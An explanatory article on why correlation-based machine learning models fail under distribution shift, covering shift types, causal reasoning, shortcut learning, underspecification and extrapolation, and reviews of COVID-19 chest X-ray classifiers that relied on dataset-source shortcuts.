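# Out-of-Distribution Limits of Correlation-Based Machine Learning and Its Use in Novel Crises

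## What does it mean to use a model outside its training distribution?

Machine learning is a family of methods in which an algorithm selects a prediction rule because it fits past records well. Most such rules are correlational, meaning that they use statistical regularities in the records without modeling what produced them. Hospitals use these rules to read scans and flag patients at risk, and public health agencies use them to forecast epidemics. The training distribution is the probability distribution the records came from, and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). A rule that predicts well on the training distribution may predict badly outside it. A new epidemic produces a lot of OOD data because it changes who falls ill, what doctors measure and how people behave, often within weeks.

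### Fitting a model and testing it

Supervised learning, the most common form of machine learning, starts from examples whose answers are already known. For instance, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals to model a patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks. Each example pairs a set of inputs X (here 91, such as laboratory results and admission details) with an outcome Y (died or survived).

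The algorithm then searches a family of candidate functions f for one whose predictions f(X) lie close to Y. A loss function L puts a number on each miss, for example the squared difference (Y − f(X))². Ideally the algorithm would minimise the expected loss over every patient on whom doctors will ever use the model. As Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, point out, nobody can compute that quantity without having seen all possible patients. The algorithm minimises the average loss over the n available examples instead:

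(1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

Because this is an average, a group that makes up one percent of the records supplies about one percent of the terms, so a function can do badly on that group with little effect on its overall score.

A flexible function can also fit chance patterns in its training examples, so developers hold back a test set that plays no part in choosing the model. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) gives a guarantee for the score on this set: for a single fixed rule and n test cases, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). With 1,000 test cases and a margin of five percentage points, this probability is less than one percent.

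The guarantee holds only if all cases, past and future, come independently from the same distribution, a condition statisticians abbreviate as "i.i.d." If future patients come from a different distribution, the test score is still a good estimate of how the model performs on the old distribution, but not of how it will perform on those patients. A bigger test set from the old source makes the estimate more precise without correcting this mismatch.

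This matters more in some cases than in others. In validation, one algorithm for retinopathy, a disease of the retina, had a sensitivity of 87%, the share of people with the disease whom it flagged. In public clinics in northern India, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, sensitivity was 60–80%, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom the algorithm correctly cleared, fell as low as 14%, partly because the cameras took poorer images than those in the validation set. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% were less accurate on external data. Many lost only a little, but nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 of AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing).

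External validation, which means testing a model on data from another place or time, guards only against the differences that the new data contain. Dockès and colleagues note that if severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere, every dataset will underrepresent them.

### Three ways a distribution can shift

A distribution shift is any change, between training and use, in the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs and outcomes. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting that distribution:

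P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given the inputs, which a predictive model estimates, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of the inputs given the outcome. The standard taxonomy classifies distribution shifts by which of these distributions changed and which stayed the same.

In **covariate shift**, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then applied to older ones. If age is among the inputs and a 70-year-old with given test results faces the same risk as before, the old relationship still holds, but the model may have learned it well only where the training data were dense. Dockès and colleagues tested this on the UK Biobank, a large British health study, by training models on 90,000 participants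 to predict who smoked. When tested on older people, models trained on younger people did worse than models trained on older people. A flexible model outperformed a linear one with or without the shift. The standard remedy for covariate shift, giving extra weight to the training examples most typical of the target population, helped the linear model but harmed the flexible one.

**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. For example, a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of prevention campaigns that lower the infection rate without changing how the disease presents in infected people. P(Y) can also differ greatly between sites. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 27 of 103 cases from Emory University were malignant, compared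 with 36 of 78 in the test set from Duke University and 447 of 449 in a commercial dataset.

**Concept shift** changes P(Y|X), so the same inputs imply a different outcome. For example, patients with the same tumour measurements may have different recurrence rates at two cancer centres because the standards of care differ. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) identifies this cause and another, differences in unrecorded genetic or other factors. New equipment can have a similar effect. If a different scanner renders the same disease differently, P(X|Y) changes, and a given pattern of pixels no longer implies the same probability of disease as before.

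Concept shift is the most serious of the three for a correlational model. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) observes that no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. The training data contains no information about such changes, so adapting the model requires either new labelled cases or an assumption about what changed.

### A worked case of label shift

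Take a test, or a model that outputs "positive" or "negative", with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A doctor with a positive result in hand wants a different number, the positive predictive value: the probability that this patient is ill. By Bayes' rule it depends on prevalence, the share of the tested population that has the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

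Suppose that 20% of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test flags 180 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones. About 69% of the 260 positives are then correct. If prevalence falls to 2%, the same test flags 18 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only about 16% of the 116 positives are correct. The test gives the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 patients in both cases, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the change. *The Sky Has Its Limits in COVID-19 Testing* runs the same calculation for other prevalences and finds that 8.3% of positives are correct at a prevalence of 1% and 79.4% at 30%.

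P(Y|X) has therefore changed here too, but unlike in concept shift, P(X|Y) has not, so simple arithmetic can correct the prediction. At 20% prevalence, the odds that a positive patient is ill are 180 to 80, or 2.25. Multiplying by the ratio of the new prior odds (2/98) to the old (20/80) gives odds of 0.184, which is again a probability of about 16%. This correction requires no retraining, but it does require the new prevalence, which is often uncertain early in an outbreak. The fixed 90% is also an idealisation. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes but acknowledges that they can vary indirectly with prevalence.

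### Observing a variable and setting it

The taxonomy describes how the data changed but not why. Butler and colleagues imagine a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that fails at a second hospital. The inputs there have a different distribution, so the investigators reweight the training data as they would for covariate shift, but this barely helps. The model fails because the second hospital uses different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the investigators should have calibrated the measurements. Finding such a cause requires a description of how the data arise.

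A causal diagram is such a description. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value would change the likelihood of B, with all else held constant. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, use an example with three variables:

vitamin D level ← sunlight → damage to skin cells

Sunlight is a common cause, or confounder, of high vitamin D levels and skin damage, so the two are correlated although neither affects the other. A high vitamin D level therefore helps predict skin damage, but in this diagram a vitamin D pill would have no effect on the skin.

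The notation for this difference comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. P(Y|X=x) is the probability of Y among people who happen to have X=x. P(Y|do(X=x)) is the probability of Y if someone sets X to x for everybody. In the diagram, the do-operator deletes every arrow that points into X, fixes X at the chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms alone. With a single common cause U, the two quantities are:

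P(Y|X=x) = Σ P(Y|x, u) × P(u|x)

P(Y|do(X=x)) = Σ P(Y|x, u) × P(u)

Both sums run over the values u of the common cause U, but their weights differ because observing X gives evidence about U and setting X does not. In an extreme case worked out in *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026), 30% of people get strong sun, and exactly those people have high vitamin D and damaged skin. Among people with high vitamin D, the probability of skin damage is therefore 1. If a health service raised everyone's vitamin D with pills, the probability of damage across the population would stay at 0.3.

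Correlations can still be useful for prediction. In Seldin's example, boxers rarely wear glasses, so boxing is a fair predictor of good eyesight, even though boxing lessons will not improve anyone's eyesight. Dockès and colleagues make the same point about fever, which is a useful sign whether it causes a disorder or results from it. They also warn that statistical adjustments meant to remove confounding generally make pure predictions worse. Correlation is enough as long as the process that generated the data does not change. An intervention changes that process, so new cases no longer come from the training distribution.

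### What makes a crisis novel for a model

Mixed shifts are ordinary, and Butler and colleagues judge that in healthcare they are more common than not. A crisis is novel for a model when several shifts happen at once, there are few labelled cases to correct for them, measurement is changing, and people's responses alter the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

The first months of COVID-19 had all of these features. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) tracked alerts from a widely used sepsis warning system as the disease arrived. Between the third week before each hospital system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after, the number of inpatients fell by 35%, while the share who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average,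 and many had a disease that did not exist when the developers built the model. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, and the study does not show how much the model's predictions had deteriorated.

Correcting a model requires labelled outcomes, which arrive late. If a model predicts two-week mortality, nobody can score a prediction of survival until two weeks have passed. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of more than 109,000 cases at one German university hospital, notes that nobody could foresee at the start of the pandemic how far the data would shift, so models could be adjusted only in retrospect. The way cases were labelled also changed. Butler and colleagues report that COVID-19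 had no code of its own in the international classification of diseases until April 2020, and that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

People's responses to a prediction can also invalidate it, even if it was sound when the forecaster made it. Seldin gives the example of a forecast of congestion on a computer network. If engineers reroute traffic because of the forecast, the congestion never occurs. Similarly, a forecast that hospital wards will overflow in an epidemic may prompt a lockdown that prevents this. A government weighing a lockdown needs P(Y|do(lockdown)), the probability of outcome Y if it imposes one. A model fitted to past behaviour instead estimates P(Y|X), the probability of Y given observed conditions X, and the past data may contain no lockdowns.

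A crisis affects some datasets more than others. Subasri and colleagues found no shift in the Toronto data when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but a shift did appear in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Whether a model is being used outside its training distribution therefore has to be assessed separately for each model, place and time.

An event can be rare without being novel. An unusually severe influenza winter is rare, but the training data still contain similar patients, though too few of them. In principle, reweighting can correct for this by multiplying each example's loss by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training. If a type of patient makes up 1% of the training records and 20% of new admissions, each such record gets a weight of 20. In a dataset of 10,000 records, 100 records then represent a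 fifth of all patients, so estimates are still possible but noisy.

Reweighting the training data cannot correct for a new kind of event, because the event's probability in that data is zero and calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart failure dataset that includes only men, which no set of weights can turn into a sample of men and women. Castro and colleagues state more generally that there is no guarantee a model will work on kinds of variation missing from its training data. Missing variation can be hard to spot. The first COVID-19 patients arrived with fever, cough and low oxygen, which were already common in hospital records. The relationship between those signs and patients' outcomes was new, and checking that every input lies within its historical range cannot detect such a change.

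## Why do learned correlations break when conditions change?

Training favours whatever predicts past records best, whether or not the relationship will last. A small artificial example shows what this can cost. Suppose a model must sort objects into two equally common classes by their shape and colour. Shape agrees with the correct label 75% of the time, both in training and in use. Colour agrees with it 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in use. If the two features err independently of each other, 1,000 objects divide up as follows:

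| Features that give the correct label | Training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 675 | 75 |
| Colour only | 225 | 25 |
| Shape only | 75 | 675 |
| Neither | 25 | 225 |

Shape and colour conflict for 300 of the training objects, and colour is right for 225 of those. The rule with the fewest training errors therefore follows colour in every conflict. Because the two features give the same prediction for all the other objects, this rule is equivalent to predicting from colour alone. It gets 900 of 1,000 objects right in training and 100 in use. A classifier that used only shape would get 750 right in both settings.

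Developers would not detect this problem with a held-out test set from the training distribution, because colour is a better predictor than shape there too. Fokoué (2026) states the general version as a theorem in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*: minimising error in a single environment produces a predictor that uses whatever spurious correlations that environment contains.

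Adding records from the new conditions to the training set helps, but it takes a lot of them. Colour remains the better guide until its overall agreement with the label falls below 75%. That happens once the new records make up about 19% of the set, a share that developers are unlikely to have in the first weeks of an outbreak. The kind of variation matters too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) tested standard methods on a benchmark of artificially coloured handwritten digits and found that they did badly on images where the link between colour and label was reversed. Adding a training set with a weaker link in the familiar direction did not close the gap between the worst and the typical result, but adding one with a reversed link narrowed it considerably. Some methods, such as invariant risk minimisation, try to use such differences between training sets.

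### Shortcuts

*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that machine learning researchers typically call a correlation spurious if it does not hold at test time. By that standard, a correlation can be non-causal without being spurious, such as the one between a fever and the illness that produces it. A model that relies on a spurious correlation instead of the intended signal has learned a shortcut.

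Shortcuts often come from the way people produced the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink was useful evidence in the training images because it recorded a doctor's opinion, possibly based on information that the photograph lacked. In use, the model is supposed to help doctors form that opinion, so they would not have drawn the ink yet. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a similar problem with chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

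A model can rely on a shortcut even when the intended feature is good enough on its own. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found that simple linear classifiers can fail in this way on easy tasks. They traced the failures to two kinds of imbalance that a spurious correlation creates in the data, one geometric and one statistical. The statistical imbalance matters because gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error, quickly gives weight to a feature that agrees with most examples and may take very long to remove that weight.

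### Equal test scores, different models

In the colour example, the training data favour the wrong rule, but training data can also favour neither rule. If shape also agreed with the label 90% of the time, colour would be right in half of the cases where the two disagreed, and a classifier could use either feature and score 90%. In use, a classifier that used colour would still fall to 10%, while one that used shape would stay at 90%. D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for this problem, in which the same training procedure can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that initialise the model, then determine which predictor the developers get.

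Their simplest demonstration uses an epidemic model that divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered. The number of infected people changes each day by

β × (I/N) × S − I/D

where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Data from this period reveal the difference but not β and D separately.

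For instance, β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.1 per day. The reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, starts at β × D, so it is 1.2 if people stay infectious for two days and 3 if they stay infectious for twenty. At the peak, about 1.5% of the population is infected in the first case and about 30% in the second. In their own simulation, D'Amour and colleagues found two sets of values that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure started.

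This simulation used a correct mechanistic model, so underspecification is not limited to correlational methods. However, epidemiologists can estimate D independently of the model, from studies of infected patients, whereas most parameters of a neural network don't correspond to anything that can be measured separately.

The same team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

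The team found similar variation in medical models. Two versions of a retinopathy classifier had nearly identical calibration (agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the disease occurred) on the four camera types in their training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth. Evidence for a dermatology model was weaker, since chance could explain most of the variation between skin types. In genetics, the researchers built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank. The small differences in performance barely predicted how the predictors ranked on participants from other backgrounds (rank correlation 0.135).

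These results limit what external validation can show. A successful test at another hospital supports only the model tested there. If the developers retrain it, even with the same code and data, the new version may behave differently at that hospital, and they would have to test it again.

### Predicting beyond the range of the data

Models also differ in what they do with inputs beyond those in their training data. Suppose that weekly cases in an outbreak have been 100, 200, 400 and 800, and that four models predict future cases from the week number:

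| Model | Week 5 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tree | At most 800 | At most 800 |
| Straight line fitted to all four weeks | 950 | 1,640 |
| ReLU neural network | About 1,200 | About 2,400 |
| Exponential curve | 1,600 | 12,800 |

A regression tree splits the training examples into groups and predicts the average outcome of the group to which a new case belongs. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so if the largest outcome in the training data is 800, the tree can never predict more than 800. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, so it has the same limit.

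A ReLU, a common unit in neural networks, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged, so a network of ReLUs computes a function made of straight pieces. Beyond the data, the function continues along its outermost piece. The figures in the table assume that this piece runs through the last two points and adds 400 cases a week; the exact slope would depend on the training.

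In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that a ReLU network's predictions usually become linear close to the training data, though in principle this could happen much farther away. They trained networks on various curved functions and found that straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly in every case (R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). They also proved that predictions approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin, but only for two-layer networks under idealised assumptions, including infinite width. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, square-root and cosine functions, but they extrapolated linear functions well, provided that the training data covered all directions. Xu and colleagues note that spurious correlations violate this condition because some combinations of features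 are missing. For example, a photo collection may show camels only in deserts.

More data from the same range do not solve the problem. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network with twelve ReLU units on the function x², using between 5 and 150 points. The error within the training range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the network placed the joints between its straight pieces better. Outside the range it would still continue in a straight line. The proof by Xu and colleagues covers only ReLU, and many newer networks use smoother units such as GELU. Rocha and colleagues found that their GELU network diverged from the target on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side.

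A different choice of inputs or outputs can solve the problem. If the ReLU network predicts the logarithm of cases, doubling becomes a straight line, and continuing that line gives 1,600. Even a regression tree gives the right answer if it predicts the ratio of each week's cases to the previous week's, which has always been 2. Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about graph neural networks, which process data on connected objects and can solve problems such as finding shortest paths. These networks extrapolated to larger graphs when their designers built in the non-linear step the task required.

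However, the designers have to know which assumption to build in, and the right one can change during an epidemic. Doubling describes the first weeks reasonably well, but by week 20 it implies 52 million new cases a week. The curve doesn't account for people becoming immune or changing their behaviour.

Rocha and colleagues defend the stronger claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its internal representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This is plausible if generalising means giving exact answers. But a forecast only has to be close enough to be useful, and a straight-line projection may be close enough over one or two weeks.

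The first observations from new conditions may not show which model is right. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) tested this with candidate formulas that agree within the training range and diverge outside it. Using slightly noisy data from a thin strip next to the edge of the range, the researchers picked the formula with the lowest error further out in 57% to 72% of trials, depending on the set-up. Ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, did so in 81%. Near the edge, the formulas had barely begun to diverge, so noise could hide the difference.

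### What theory can guarantee

Learning theory does set a limit on how much worse a classifier can get. The best-known result comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, summarise it as a sum of three terms:

error in use ≤ error in the training domain + divergence between the domains + error of the best joint predictor

Developers can estimate the **training-domain error** with a held-out test. The **divergence** measures how much the inputs have changed in ways that matter to the family of rules. In the standard version, it is the largest change, between the old domain and the new, in how often any two rules from the family disagree. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs alone. The **best joint predictor** is the single rule with the lowest total error across both domains, and that total is its term in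 the bound. The term is large when no rule in the family works well in both domains.

In the colour and shape example, the colour classifier has a training error of 0.1. Colour and shape disagree on 30% of objects in training and 70% in use, and no other pair of rules based on these two features has a larger change in disagreement, so the divergence is 0.4. The best joint predictor uses shape and has an error of 0.25 in each domain, which adds 0.5. The bound is therefore 1.0. This is correct, since the colour classifier's actual error in use is 0.9, but uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 1. The shape classifier has a bound of 1.15, although its actual error is only 0.25, so choosing the classifier with the lower bound would mean choosing colour, which has the higher error in use.

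The last term is the hardest to check. Suppose investigators have new, unlabelled objects whose shape and colour now conflict 70% of the time. Colour's agreement with the label may have fallen from 90% to 10%, or shape's may have fallen to 25% while colour's stayed at 90%. The objects would look the same either way, but the colour classifier would be right 10% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second. Investigators can't tell which has happened without labels from the new domain or an assumption about which relationship is stable.

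Methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data therefore depend on such assumptions, even when they work well on benchmarks. The method in *ALSA* (2025) kept its average error below ten percentage points on every dataset tested, while each competing method exceeded that on at least one. *ALSA* still acknowledges that no method can guarantee a correct estimate under all conditions.

Deshmukh and colleagues explain that the bound also does not carry over directly to object detection, where a model first proposes regions of an image and then classifies them. The theorem assumes a fixed input distribution, but the later stage receives inputs that the earlier stage selected, so any change to the model also changes the distribution of those inputs.

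### Does better accuracy carry over?

Models that do better on familiar data have often done better on unfamiliar data too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) documents this pattern in more than 3,000 trained models. When each model's accuracy on the training distribution is plotted against its accuracy on a shifted one, using a stretched scale, the points often fall close to a line. For 1,060 classifiers of small photographs, tested on a newer set built to resemble the original test set, R² was 0.997. For models tested on satellite images from later years, it was 0.984. Changing the type of model, the amount of training data or the length of training changed both accuracies but rarely moved a point off the line.

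Most models still lost accuracy under the shift, so the pattern was more about how models ranked than how reliable they were. Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to it. In one, models had to recognise tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that had contributed no training data and stained and imaged its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

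Models that are more accurate on familiar data are generally more accurate on new data too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging can produce this pattern, which many researchers had taken as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. They trained 1,800 models to recognise whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system outside the training data. Across all of these images, the models' accuracy on familiar data and on new data had a correlation of 0.86. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for images on which the relationship reversed. They found a set of 55,000, more than three quarters of the total, with a correlation of −0.60, meaning that models that did better on familiar data tended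 to do worse on those images.

A search for negative correlations might find some by chance, so the researchers selected the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. The reversal remained even when the two groups had different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficult cases or wrong labels alone do not explain the reversal. The largest subset with a clearly negative correlation covered about half of a collection of online comments but only 6% of a set of sketches.

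The causes of the reversal are less clear. Some diagnoses of the lining of the lungs were more common in the selected X-rays (68%, compared with 61% overall), but that difference hardly explains the reversal. The search also requires labels for the new images, so a hospital could not use it to find the affected patients before it knew their diagnoses.

Higher accuracy does not reliably make out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs easier to detect either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared the accuracy of image classifiers with how well various methods could use those classifiers to detect OOD inputs. Detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of a standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly.

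*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the problem stayed hidden because most benchmarks do not change spurious correlations enough to do harm. In the colour example, if colour's agreement with the label fell only from 90% to 80%, the colour classifier, which was better in training, would still beat the shape classifier by 80% to 75%. A benchmark with this shift would therefore make colour look safe. The ranking reverses only when colour's agreement drops below 75%. The paper derives general conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features, and finds that the link between accuracy in training and accuracy after the shift disappears when they hold. Most of the leading benchmarks it audited do not appear to meet these conditions. For better tests, it recommends looking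 for real-world events that changed such correlations, and gives a pandemic as an example.

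## How did medical AI tools perform during the COVID-19 pandemic?

COVID-19 was a novel crisis that tested both the models researchers built for the new disease and the older ones hospitals already used. Most of the new diagnostic models either did far better on their developers' data than elsewhere or were never properly tested. Some scores for predicting which patients would get worse held up reasonably well, including one from before the pandemic.

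### How developers built X-ray classifiers

In the first months of the pandemic, laboratory tests for the virus were scarce and results could take days, but nearly every hospital had an X-ray machine. A model that recognised COVID-19 on chest X-rays could have helped diagnose patients when tests were unavailable or slow. Developers needed images of people with and without the disease to train one. The negatives came from large archives that predated 2020, but the positives had to come from small new collections. *Harnessing Machine Learning in Early COVID-19 Detection and Prognosis* (Dabbagh, Jamal and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 66 studies from the first half of 2020, of which 42 used publicly available data. The most common source of positive images was a collection assembled by the researcher Joseph Cohen, and the most common source of negatives was Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets.

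COVIDx, a public dataset that combines five collections, shows the consequence. Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, used a version with one image per patient:

| Source | Normal | Other pneumonia | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large archive | 8,851 | 6,012 | 0 |
| Four small collections | 0 | 28 | 421 |

A rule that labels every image from the small collections as COVID-19 and every image from the archive as something else would make only 28 mistakes in 15,312 images, without using any information about the lungs.

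An image's source is easy to recognise. Trivedi and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to the outputs of a network trained only on everyday photographs, and it identified which of the five collections an image came from with an average AUC of 0.95. When they blanked out everything except the lungs and evened out the contrast, the AUC fell only to 0.84.

Some datasets had an even more obvious confounder, the patients' age. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, list a dozen studies whose negative images showed children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were on average over 40. A model could then separate the two groups by ribcage size alone. Michael Roberts, a mathematician who reviewed many of these models, told the University of Cambridge that such a model was useful at most for telling children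 from adults.

Testing on held-out images from the same collections cannot reveal the problem, because an image's source predicts its label there too. The same is true of testing on new images if researchers combine them in the same way. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) lists an imaging model whose developers tested it on infected patients from China and uninfected patients from the United States. The model had a C index of 0.996, which equals the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome.

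### What the X-ray models learned

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated such models by rebuilding them. Their first dataset followed common practice by combining 408 COVID-19 images from the Cohen collection, many of them cropped from scientific papers, with 112,120 images from a single American hospital. The second, meant to be cleaner, had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained a standard image network on each dataset, then tested each network on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from the other.

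The networks trained on the first dataset did very well on its held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. To the researchers' surprise, the networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and badly on outside images. Although the Spanish images all came from the same region, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets dated from different periods.

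Ben Ahmed and colleagues found the same pattern after cropping their images to the lungs. A model trained on positive images from Germany and negative images from the United States had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from others. When both classes came from Valencia, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63. An AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing, so the model tended to rank infected patients below uninfected ones. A feature of the images' source could cause this reversal if it happened to be more common among the negatives in the new data, whereas a weak but genuine sign of disease would not.

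DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. One was that the models were too complex, but the performance of simpler models dropped too. The researchers built hundreds of variants, and Janizek said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that changing the architecture had mattered much less than changing the data. Another possible explanation was concept shift, because images in scientific papers tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have clear lungs. The team therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

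To find out which features the networks used, the team first made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to make COVID-negative images resemble positive ones and vice versa. It changed how opaque the lungs looked, a real sign of the disease, but also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

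Finally, the researchers edited images by hand. When they swapped the side markers of one positive and one negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders up to the top corners raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they show how strongly such features can affect a prediction but don't measure the average effect.

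Some of the performance that remained on the other dataset also came from cues other than signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at hospitals that contributed no training data. If men are overrepresented among infected patients at both the old and the new hospital, a model that relies on sex will beat guessing at both. Hospitals also tend to X-ray very ill patients in bed, from front to back, so the direction can be a clue to severe illness at any hospital. The researchers concluded that signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. A model can therefore pass external validation by using a shortcut that works at both hospitals.

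DeGrave and colleagues recommend that developers use explanation methods like these before a model reaches patients, but the methods don't always give a clear answer. Ben Ahmed and colleagues retrained a model with 80 positive and 80 negative images from new sources. The model became more accurate on those sources, but they could not tell from heat maps whether it still relied on shortcuts. Interpreting a map also requires a radiologist's knowledge of which features are medically irrelevant.

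These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school that their clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually relied on laboratory tests (Allen School, 2021). Several hospitals had installed at least one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### Reviews of the new models

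Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for every paper from January to early October 2020 that presented a new machine learning model for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 papers, of which 415 were relevant. Only 61 passed the quality screening (62 in the published version), and the reviewers judged that none of the models in them was of potential clinical use.

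The choice of patients created a high risk of bias in 45 of the 61 papers. In 47, the developers tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an external test, but one used a dataset that already contained the training images. Many papers that failed the screening left out basic information. Of the 215 rejected deep learning papers, 132 did not properly explain how the developers chose their final model.

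A high risk of bias means that a model's reported accuracy is probably too high, by an unknown amount, but it does not prove that the model fails. Dabbagh and colleagues were more lenient, rating the risk "unclear" for 56% of their studies and concluding that machine learning can identify COVID-19 with high accuracy. Most of the studies reported accuracy above 90%, but 71% had drawn their infected and uninfected subjects from separate populations. A model could also reach high accuracy on such data by using a shortcut, such as differences between the populations that are unrelated to infection.

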